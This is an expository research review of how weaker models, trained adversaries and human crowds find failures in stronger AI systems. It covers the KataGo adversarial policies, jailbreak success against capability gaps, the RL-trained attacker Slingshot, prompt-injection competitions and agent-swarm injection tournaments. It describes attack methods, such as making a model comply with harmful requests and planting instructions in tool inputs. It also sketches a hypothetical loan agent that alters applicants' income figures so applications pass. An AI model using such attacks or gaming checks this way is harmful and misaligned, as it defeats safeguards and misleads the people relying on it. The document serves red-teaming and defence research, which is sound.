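Developers of language models can compare a large model with a smaller one instead of with an earlier version. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) did this for terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to do jobs such as repairing software or configuring a server. They compared two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters. They used GPT-5 to sort a sample of each model's failed runs by what had gone wrong.

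The most common problems included repeating steps, disobeying the task's instructions and checking the work inadequately. All three were common in every model's failed runs, but more so in the small models' runs. Failing to stop at a sensible point was about equally common across the models. A developer could reasonably use a small model to learn what kinds of mistake to look for in a large one, though the study included only one large model and relied on GPT-5's classifications.

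A failure predictor needs more than this, because it has to pick out particular tasks. Suvarna and colleagues give two examples, with 32 attempts by each model:

| Task | Qwen3.5-9B successes | GLM-5.2 successes |
|---|---|---|
| mlflow-register | 1 | 29 |
| token-auth-websocket | 0 | 26 |

A predictor trained on Qwen's results would rate both tasks as almost certain failures, although GLM-5.2 usually succeeds at both. It would also have almost no evidence about which is riskier for GLM-5.2. The toy formula stops working here because a probability can't exceed 1. When a weak model fails at nearly everything, its failures are little evidence of which tasks are harder, so a weaker model is most informative when it often succeeds.

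*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions and found a similar mix. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, which suggests shared misconceptions. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, while the best model got only 90.5% right, so at least four in five of its errors were on questions that some lower-scoring model answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but a tester who looked only where every weaker model failed would miss most of the best model's errors.

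*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to make the same mistakes if both were accurate or if they shared features such as a developer. This suggests that a close predecessor will usually be a better guide to an agent's failures than a much weaker model.

### Carrying failures from a cheaper model to a stronger one

A tester without training records can search for inputs that make a cheaper model fail and then try them on the real target. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called CatAttack. The target was DeepSeek R1, which is slow and expensive to test because it reasons at length before answering, so CatAttack searched on DeepSeek V3, a weaker model from the same family.

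The researchers began with 1,618 maths problems that V3 had solved. GPT-4o repeatedly added distracting text to each problem, while another model checked V3's answers against the correct ones. Within 20 rounds per problem, this made V3 fail on 574 of them, or 35%. R1 then gave wrong answers to about 114 of those 574 altered problems, or 20%.

Not all of these were real failures. People checked the altered problems and found that only 60% had kept their original meaning. R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves about 55 real failures, or roughly one in ten of the problems that had made V3 fail. This rate is still high, given that R1 got only 1.5% of a separate sample of unaltered problems wrong.

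Rajeev and colleagues also picked out three short pieces of text that they could add to any problem. They report that the three together tripled R1's error rate on 225 problems, from 1.5% to 4.5%. But the combined figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three texts led to an error, which gives R1 more chances to fail. Individually, one text had no effect, and the other two multiplied the error rate by 1.7 and 2. These effects are uncertain because R1 made so few errors to begin with.

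Failures can also carry over when the gap between models is larger. *SEAL* (2026) reports that one type of attack developed on small open models also worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5, while a second type, which depends on how a model handles contradictions, carried over less well.

Weaker models can also help estimate ordinary error rates. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter model to choose which test questions people should label for a model ten times larger. They weighted the results to keep the estimate unbiased, much as in importance sampling. In their experiments, this typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with choosing questions at random. The gain is small compared with those for the humanoid, probably because random samples already contain many errors when errors are common.

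### Making a less safe copy

A tester with white-box access can make a less safe version of the target. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of five small open models to make harmful replies more likely. They sampled replies from each altered model and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

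This needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to give similar estimates. About 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. One reply per request can miss failures this rare. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, so the method's value for agents is still uncertain.

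In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) went further by retraining the copy to produce a chosen rare event more often. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion in two small models, mostly for simple events such as a particular word appearing. They warn that the estimate will usually be too low if the copy almost never produces one kind of failure. The usual diagnostic, which measures how uneven the weights are, can miss this problem because the missing failures never enter the sample.

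### Failures that appear only with greater ability

Some failures require skills that weaker versions don't have. Suppose the bank's loan agent could not edit applicants' records early in training. The finished agent can, and it sometimes changes an income figure so that an application meets the rules. Earlier versions couldn't do this, so the training records contain no examples of it. The predictor may rate these applications as especially safe because earlier versions handled them without trouble. A search that tests only the applications rated most likely to cause a failure will then miss them.

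Importance sampling can in principle find such failures, but it runs few tests where they occur. In the humanoid example, the finished agent might have learned a faster way of moving that makes it fall from 1 in 10,000 ordinary poses. This would double its true failure rate to about 2 in 10,000, but the predictor, trained on slower versions of the agent, would still rate ordinary poses as almost perfectly safe.

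The tester uses about 5,000 of its 10,000 tests on ordinary poses, so it has about a 61% chance of seeing none of the new falls. If it sees none, it will report a rate close to 1 in 10,000. If it sees one, that fall counts as two, and the estimate jumps to about 3 in 10,000. The method is still unbiased, but its most likely estimate is about half the true rate.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, and using the estimate from the random tests if they find several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. It may also find failures that no earlier version had, but only as often as random testing alone would.

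## Weak adversaries trained to beat superhuman Go programs

A failure predictor learns from an agent's past runs, while an adversary is a tester that learns by repeatedly trying to make one target agent fail and adjusting between attempts. Researchers call the strategy it learns an adversarial policy.

The best-known adversaries play the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. The adversaries beat KataGo almost every time but lost to human amateurs.

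In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when the players pass one after the other. Each player then gets one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only they surround.

### How KataGo learns

KataGo is built around a neural network that takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning.

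KataGo improves on the network's first guess by looking ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position with each search step. To decide where to look next, it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

average value + α × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *P* is the policy's probability for the move, *N* is the number of positions explored from this point, *n* is the number explored after this move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours plausible moves that the search has barely examined, and it shrinks as *n* grows. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the moves worst for KataGo. After a set number of steps, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

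In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator describes how KataGo uses search to train its network. The network plays better with search than without it, so KataGo plays a huge number of games against itself using search. It then trains the network's policy to predict the moves the search chose and its value estimate to predict who won. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

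The version that Wang and colleagues attacked plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players when it uses no search. With 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

Self-play can leave weaknesses in a Go program because, in practice, it covers only the kinds of position that two copies of the same player tend to reach. It can remove an obvious flaw, since the program will sometimes exploit the flaw in games against itself and then learn to avoid it. Idealised forms of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

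### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries with a modified version of KataGo's training method. In each game, the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

They also changed the search. In self-play, KataGo can use its own policy to predict the opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary instead predicted replies by running the target's network on each position in its search. This models a target perfectly if the target doesn't search, but underestimates one that does. Perfectly modeling a target that uses 4,096 search steps would take about 4,096 times as much computing, so the researchers mostly used the simpler method.

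The adversary's network began with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against the full-strength target. But KataGo's developers publish versions saved throughout its training, so the adversary started against an early version and moved to a later one each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the latest version with search turned off, it faced that version with more and more search, up to 131,072 steps per move. The easier opponents gave it partial feedback, much as code coverage does for a fuzzer.

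An attack that worked on one version of KataGo didn't always work on another. The adversary that beat the latest version also beat one from about a quarter of the way through training, but did poorly against an even earlier one. Attacks on that early version did poorly against both later ones. Training against a sequence of opponents still helped because the adversary kept learning.

### Two ways to beat KataGo

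The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary wins by taking one corner of the board and leaving stray stones in the area that KataGo controls. KataGo could capture these stones but passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer rules used, KataGo gets no points for empty areas that border the adversary's stones, so it loses.

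Human players would normally agree to treat the stray stones as captured and remove them before counting. Some people have therefore suggested that KataGo was only playing in a human way. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its options for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained under these computer rules. They are right that KataGo lost under the rules it trained on, but an oracle based on human custom would probably have scored many of these games as wins for KataGo.

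This flaw was also easy to find and fix. A simple scripted strategy that required no training won almost half its games as white against the same version of KataGo. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second adversary against the patched program. It took 2,223 V100-days, which they put at 14% of KataGo's training. A later estimate puts it at 10%. The adversary used 600 search steps per move throughout:

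| Target | Target's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | None | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates are imprecise because each comes from 50 games. The true rate at 10 million steps could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. Even so, the adversary won more often than not against a program that would need over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

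The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's own stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. This estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

An amateur in KataGo's position could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first. Wu attributes KataGo's mistake to learned rules of thumb for judging whether a group is safe, which fail when the group loops back on itself. Such groups are very rare in self-play, so KataGo had few examples to learn the exception from.

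KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise and to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw before. Positions of this kind had evidently come up very rarely in ordinary use.

### Why beating KataGo doesn't require playing well

A relation is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. The Go results are also non-transitive because the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats human amateurs, but the amateurs beat the adversary.

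Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. If it had beaten everyone, it would have been a better Go player than KataGo. Its losses to amateurs show that it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so no single rating can describe all three players correctly. A tester's general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether it can make a particular target fail. Other researchers had earlier argued that games like Go become more transitive as players become more skilled. If that held for every opponent, KataGo should have been safe from a player that loses to amateurs.

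Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to trap KataGo in the same way without help from a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but Shin had a two-stone head start. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese outlet 观察者网 in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin won the deciding game with ordinary strong play, avoiding complicated fights and building up territory. The two events involved different versions and conditions, but an expert who knew the flaw could give KataGo a nine-stone head start, while Shin, playing normally, received two stones.

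### How weak the adversary was

The second adversary was very weak at Go in general. Its network had 6 blocks of layers, while KataGo's had 40 wider ones. It used far less computing in training than KataGo and, in the hardest tests, thousands of times fewer search steps per move. Still, its training took 2,223 V100-days, or about six years on a single processor, which an amateur tester could not easily afford.

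The adversary was a weak Go player but had good access to its target. This access was grey-box, meaning it could run the target's network on any position but could not read the weights. It could also play as many games as its computing budget allowed against a target that never changed. Few outside testers of a commercial agent have comparable access.

The adversary started with random weights, but its design included knowledge of Go. The researchers based it on KataGo's design, including features that KataGo's developer had made by hand for the game.

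Once training has found a flaw, other testers can exploit it with far fewer resources. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but its search was still predicting KataGo's replies, not its actual opponent's. Human players adapted better and, without access to any program's network, have used the ring attack to beat both programs, as well as Sai and FineArt.

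### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100-days against versions that had received this training. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version when that version used 4,096 search steps per move.

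Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two others:

1. **More practice positions.** KataGo's developer kept adding ring positions as players found new ones. Tseng and colleagues attacked versions from December 2023 and May 2024.
2. **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against the existing adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. During each defence, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.
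3. **A different kind of network.** KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all used convolutional networks, which process the board through small neighbourhoods. Such a network might struggle to recognise a large ring. The researchers trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached about the level of top human players with 32,768 search steps per move.

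They trained new adversaries against each. The computing figures include any earlier adversary from which the new one started.

| Defended program | Adversary | Adversary's computing, relative to target's | Wins at 512 steps | Wins at 4,096 steps | Wins at 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| More positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
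| More positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary from the rounds | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained adversary | Under 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer | Ring attack | 467% | – | – | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo's practice against rings had not protected it from this attack.

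The nine-round defence worked well against the attacks it had seen. In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary. To test whether the defence generalised, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from an early version that didn't yet use rings, without access to the intermediate versions of the defended program. It found a different ring attack and won 81% of games against the defended KataGo at 512 steps, well above the level at which KataGo is superhuman. The 5% figure makes this adversary look slightly more efficient than it was, because the target's total includes the computing spent on training its practice opponents.

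This defence seems to have weakened KataGo in ordinary games. The original version won 66% of games against the defended one when both used 4,096 search steps.

The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the only cause, but it's poor evidence that a tester needs little compute to beat a target. In total, the adversary had used more than four times as much compute as the transformer. Most of that went to the earlier attack on KataGo. The extra training against the transformer took about 410 V100-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer. Even without that extra training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 steps.

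In the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist known attacks took one-eighteenth as much computing as training the adversaries. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a much larger collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, if someone can find a way to produce them with less computing. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, since self-play alone does little to encourage exploration of unusual strategies.

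### What more search buys the target

Tseng and colleagues separate three things that people may mean by calling an agent robust:

- **Human robustness.** The agent never makes a decisive mistake that an ordinarily skilled human, taking over at that moment, would reliably avoid.
- **Training-compute robustness.** An adversary needs a lot of computing to learn to beat the agent.
- **Inference-compute robustness.** The agent quickly becomes harder to beat when it spends more computing on each decision.

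All the defended programs failed the first test. Their results on the third depended on the adversary. Giving the nine-round program eight times as much search cut the new adversary's win rate against it from 81% to 4%. Against the last adversary from those rounds, sixteen times as much search cut the adversary's win rate only from 59% to 42%. The original KataGo improved even more slowly with search. Increasing its search from 4,096 steps to 10 million, about 2,400 times as many, reduced the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%.

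Search corrects some blunders better than others. The gift attack works within two or three moves, so a little search is often enough to reveal the loss. A ring can take much longer to capture. Until the search reaches the capture, it relies on the same network that misjudges the ring, so searching more positions can repeat the same error.

Training an adversary also takes more computing when the target searches more. When Tseng and colleagues increased the target's search from 256 steps to 1,024, reaching a similar win rate took slightly more than four times as much computing, largely because each practice game took longer. A tester with a fixed amount of computing therefore gets fewer trials against a target that searches more, even if the target still has the flaw.

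By contrast, more search did not help the adversary. It did best with 128 to 600 steps per move, and searching beyond that may have made it weaker.

### KataGo since the attacks

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But Wu calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because rings can combine with other features of the board in far too many ways for the training examples to cover. The network needs training on many variations of an idea that people often learn from a few examples.

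KataGo has also become stronger. Its training site lists new large networks from March and April 2026 and more than 95 million training games in its public run. A version based on transformers followed in mid-2026. AI Sensei, a company that analyses players' games, reports fewer errors in complicated fights in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*.

Neither development shows that a new adversary would fail. The training site rates each network against a variety of others to reduce rock-paper-scissors effects, but they are all KataGo networks, so the ratings don't measure how a network would do against an opponent trained to exploit it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than KataGo's current ones, and they acknowledged that a much deeper transformer might not have the flaw. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a design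 that combines convolutional and transformer layers, which Tseng and colleagues reported was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable. The latest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so it is uncertain how well current versions would resist a newly trained adversary.

### How far Go represents other agents

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because robust agents should be easier to build there. Go programs are far better than people, an opponent can make only a limited set of moves, and resisting an opponent is already part of the game. They argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in less controlled settings.

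This is a good reason not to assume that capable systems are robust. It gives less reason to expect weak adversaries to work elsewhere, because Go is unusually convenient for the tester. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) points out that Go has two players, deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing. The tester can therefore easily tell whether the target has failed. The adversary also makes half the moves, so it has many chances to steer the target towards a rare position.

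Training an adversary against the bank's loan agent would be harder. The adversary might be able to submit only one application per run, and someone would have to decide which loan decisions were wrong before it could learn from them. It would also need a great many practice runs, which are slow and expensive with an agent. The bank could freeze a copy of its agent and give the adversary grey-box access, but that would not make the runs cheaper.

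Searches that use less compute may help. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* relies on long training and tree search, whereas MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches, without training an adversary, for situations in which an agent plays badly. It works with agents of any design, but it still requires running the target agent and recognising bad play.

There is some evidence that fixed defences fare similarly against adaptive attacks outside games. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking and a defending language model against each other, which made other adaptive attacks succeed less often but did not stop them. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests agents that use software tools and may read hidden instructions planted by an attacker. If a developer trains a detector to recognise one set of planted instructions, the attacker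 can search again for others that get past it. The defences that held up best restricted which sources the agent could use for its tools' inputs, regardless of what text it had read.

A fixed rule eliminated KataGo's passing flaw in all 1,000 test games. Such a rule works when a developer can specify exactly which actions to forbid. The ring attack has no such action to forbid, because every move KataGo makes on the way to losing the ring is legal and might be good in another position.

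## Small language models testing larger ones

The adversaries that beat KataGo were poor Go players that had trained against a single opponent. In studies of language models, when researchers only instruct a model to attack a more capable one, its success rate falls quickly as the difference in ability grows. But a small model trained to attack can beat a much larger one most of the time.

### How success falls with the capability gap

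In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used 22 open models as testers against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs. Models with safety training usually refuse to attack other models, so the researchers first undid that training in the testers, using about 1,500 harmful examples.

Each tester followed four published methods for writing jailbreaks. It wrote a prompt, saw the target's reply and a score from a judge model, and tried again, up to 25 times per request. The 50 harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public benchmark. For each pair of tester and target, the researchers used the attack success rate of the best method.

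The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. If the tester answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and the target a share *t*, the capability gap is

gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

Each term is the log-odds of a correct answer, so a given gain in accuracy counts for more when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 because the number of wrong answers halves.

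For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the gap to the log-odds of a successful attack. The median line is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Log-odds of *L* correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)). At equal ability the gap is zero, *L* is −0.79, and the tester should succeed on about 31% of requests.

| Capability gap | Example: tester's score | Example: target's score | Predicted success |
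|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 82% | 62% | 72% |
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 31% |
| −1 | 62% | 82% | 7% |
| −2 | 62% | 92% | 1% |

Each further unit in the target's favour divides the odds of success by about 5.6.

The best evidence for the curve is that predictions from a version fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results on newer reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. The curve is less certain for very large gaps. Below a gap of −3.5, the median line predicts a success rate of about 0.1%, but the observed rates are only known to have stayed under 20%, which only weakly confirms the prediction.

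Four early Llama models, the three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores. The median line excludes them. Llama 2 tends to refuse even some harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model seems to have been trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Heavy safety training can apparently protect a model from testers far more capable than itself.

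Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to forecast human testers' success, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. By the median line, that tester would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally capable target, 11% against one that scores 95%, and less than 1% against one that scores 99%. The last figure deserves little weight because the difference between 95% and 99% depends on a few questions and on any errors in the answer key. People can also use what they discover on one request in the next, whereas these methods started afresh each time.

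When the researchers gave two small testers a series of different judges, the share of requests with at least one success in 25 tries barely changed, though more capable judges were better at picking out the most promising prompt. A tester on a small budget can therefore search with a weak judge and leave careful checking until the end.

An exam score is a rough measure of skill at attacking. The testers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences than in science and technology, perhaps because attacking a model draws on persuasion. A better method of attack also shifts the whole curve. The researchers acknowledge that the curve may not apply to a weak model trained to attack, since training could improve its attacks without changing its exam score.

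### Training a small model to attack

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models, which they call investigators, to work backwards from a behaviour to the prompts likely to cause it. Training an investigator takes a lot of computing, but once trained, it can write prompts for new behaviours without a fresh search each time.

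Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained a tester called Slingshot from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Its target was an agent using the 32-billion-parameter version, which had simulated tools for jobs such as banking and sending messages. Slingshot had no tools and could only talk to the target, trying to get it to do things it would normally refuse, such as disclosing private data. The simulation checked which tools the target had used, so the oracle didn't depend on anyone's judgement.

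Slingshot was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. It had no examples of successful attacks to copy. Because successes were rare at first, another model gave partial credit for coherent attempts. This helped in much the same way as coverage helps a fuzzer, though less dramatically. It raised the final success rate from 58.5% to 67%.

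Training took 156 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors. Nellessen and Kachman then compared Slingshot with the untrained model, which had instructions to attack, on 41 new tasks with 100 attempts at each:

| Result | Untrained model | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| Chance of success within ten attempts | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| Attempts in which the target refused | 66.8% | 10.0% |
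| Attempts until first success, on tasks it ever solved | 52.3 | 1.3 |

If Slingshot had a 67% chance of success per attempt on every task, it would solve almost all of them within ten attempts. It solved only 80.4%, so it must have solved some tasks almost immediately and others rarely or never. More attempts would help little with those others.

The untrained model's 1.7% is low partly because the researchers chose 41 tasks at which it succeeded no more than 6% of the time and which the target usually refused outright. They also left out tasks at which the untrained model never succeeded, which may include the hardest ones. The improvement is real, but its size would probably differ on an unselected set of tasks.

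They then tried Slingshot on other targets without further training. The table also shows results for the untrained model with two sets of instructions, one that only stated the goal and one that told it to attack.

| Target | Untrained, plain instructions | Untrained, attack instructions | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (trained against) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
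| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.2% | 26.8% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The 56% on Gemini 2.5 Flash is a modest improvement over the 40.7% achieved by an untrained model that simply stated the goal. On the last three targets, Slingshot did worse than the untrained model with attack instructions. General ability alone can't explain why these targets were resistant, since one of them, Claude 3 Haiku, dates from early 2024 and is much less capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

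In *Learning to Inject* (2026), another small tester trained by reinforcement learning did better against GPT-5 Nano, though on a different kind of attack. It succeeded in 11.5% of cases, compared with 1.6% for the best fixed template. Gemini 2.5 Flash was easier to break, and the tester again beat the best template, 58% to 23.6%.

### Why both results can hold

The capability-gap curve describes testers that rely on general ability, but Slingshot had trained for one task. Its exam score probably changed little during training, so a curve based on exam scores would not have shown its improvement at that task.

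That improvement, from 1.7% to 67%, adds roughly 4.8 to the log-odds of success. On the median line, a tester would need to gain about 2.8 on the exam's log-odds scale to improve as much, for example by going from 50% of questions right to 94%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same training was worth only about 0.4 compared with plain instructions. The two studies used different tasks and numbers of attempts, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much a specialist's advantage can depend on the target.

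Extra attempts can also make up for a lack of ability. In Panfilov and colleagues' tests, a tester with a gap of −1 succeeded about 7% of the time when allowed 25 tries. If all requests were equally hard, each try would have a 0.3% chance of working, and 1,000 tries would succeed on about 95% of requests. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. Still, Hughes and colleagues' random alterations also succeeded far more often with more tries.

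More attempts help most when they are varied. For *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft used 2,500 Wikipedia articles on varied subjects to generate about 30,000 negotiating strategies. An agent running on GPT-5 used these strategies to buy coffee beans from another agent. The seller valued each bean at $4, so accepting less was a failure.

As the seller, GPT-5 never lost money in 1,000 negotiations against a buyer without special strategies. Against the generated strategies, it lost money in 0.5% of negotiations, compared with 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. At a rate of 0.5%, a tester needs about 600 negotiations for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

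Many of the strategies would seem absurd to a person, and an expert might never have tried them. But the buyer was as capable as the strongest seller, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model could have used them equally well.

### People against frontier agents

The largest tests of this kind have used people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long competition in which participants tried 1.8 million times to make agents running on 22 frontier models break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30.

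*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that covered 13 models and 41 scenarios. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, participants had to get the agent to take a harmful action without revealing it in its final reply. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, which is more than most real attackers would know.

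The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against every model at least once, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation emphasises in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

A crowd of this size could therefore easily find one failure, even in the most robust model, but finding most kinds of failure was much harder. In about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, participants succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition.

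The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues counted successful attacks, not separate weaknesses, so this result need not contradict the finding that new software bugs take exponentially more testing to find. For example, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Attacks carried over much better from robust models to vulnerable ones than the other way round. The researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL, an easily broken open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who practises on an easy target to save money may learn little that works on a robust one.

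### Tests on 2026 models

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, ran a tournament between recent models at Google DeepMind. In each of 100 scenarios, the tester tried to plant text that would make the target call a specific tool unrelated to its task. Most of the tools were harmless, so the experiment measured whether a target follows planted instructions, not whether it recognises danger.

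Each tester consisted of 16 copies of a model, which shared notes and could look up one another's best attempts. Together they could query the target up to 320 times per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the tester succeeded within 150 queries:

| Target | Tester: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Tester: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Tester: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tester: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
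| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

The three weaker Gemini models never broke Gemini 4 Argon, although each made about 15,000 queries. In a separate set of runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in about 1% of scenarios and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in about 3%, so the weaker Gemini models' true success rates are probably very low rather than zero. With all 320 queries, Argon broke itself in 34% of scenarios. The Gemini models ran without the separate filters that protect them in Google's products, so the products should be harder to break.

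A model that tests itself has a capability gap of zero on any benchmark, but success in those cases ranged from 13% to 83%, so the gap alone can't predict the result.

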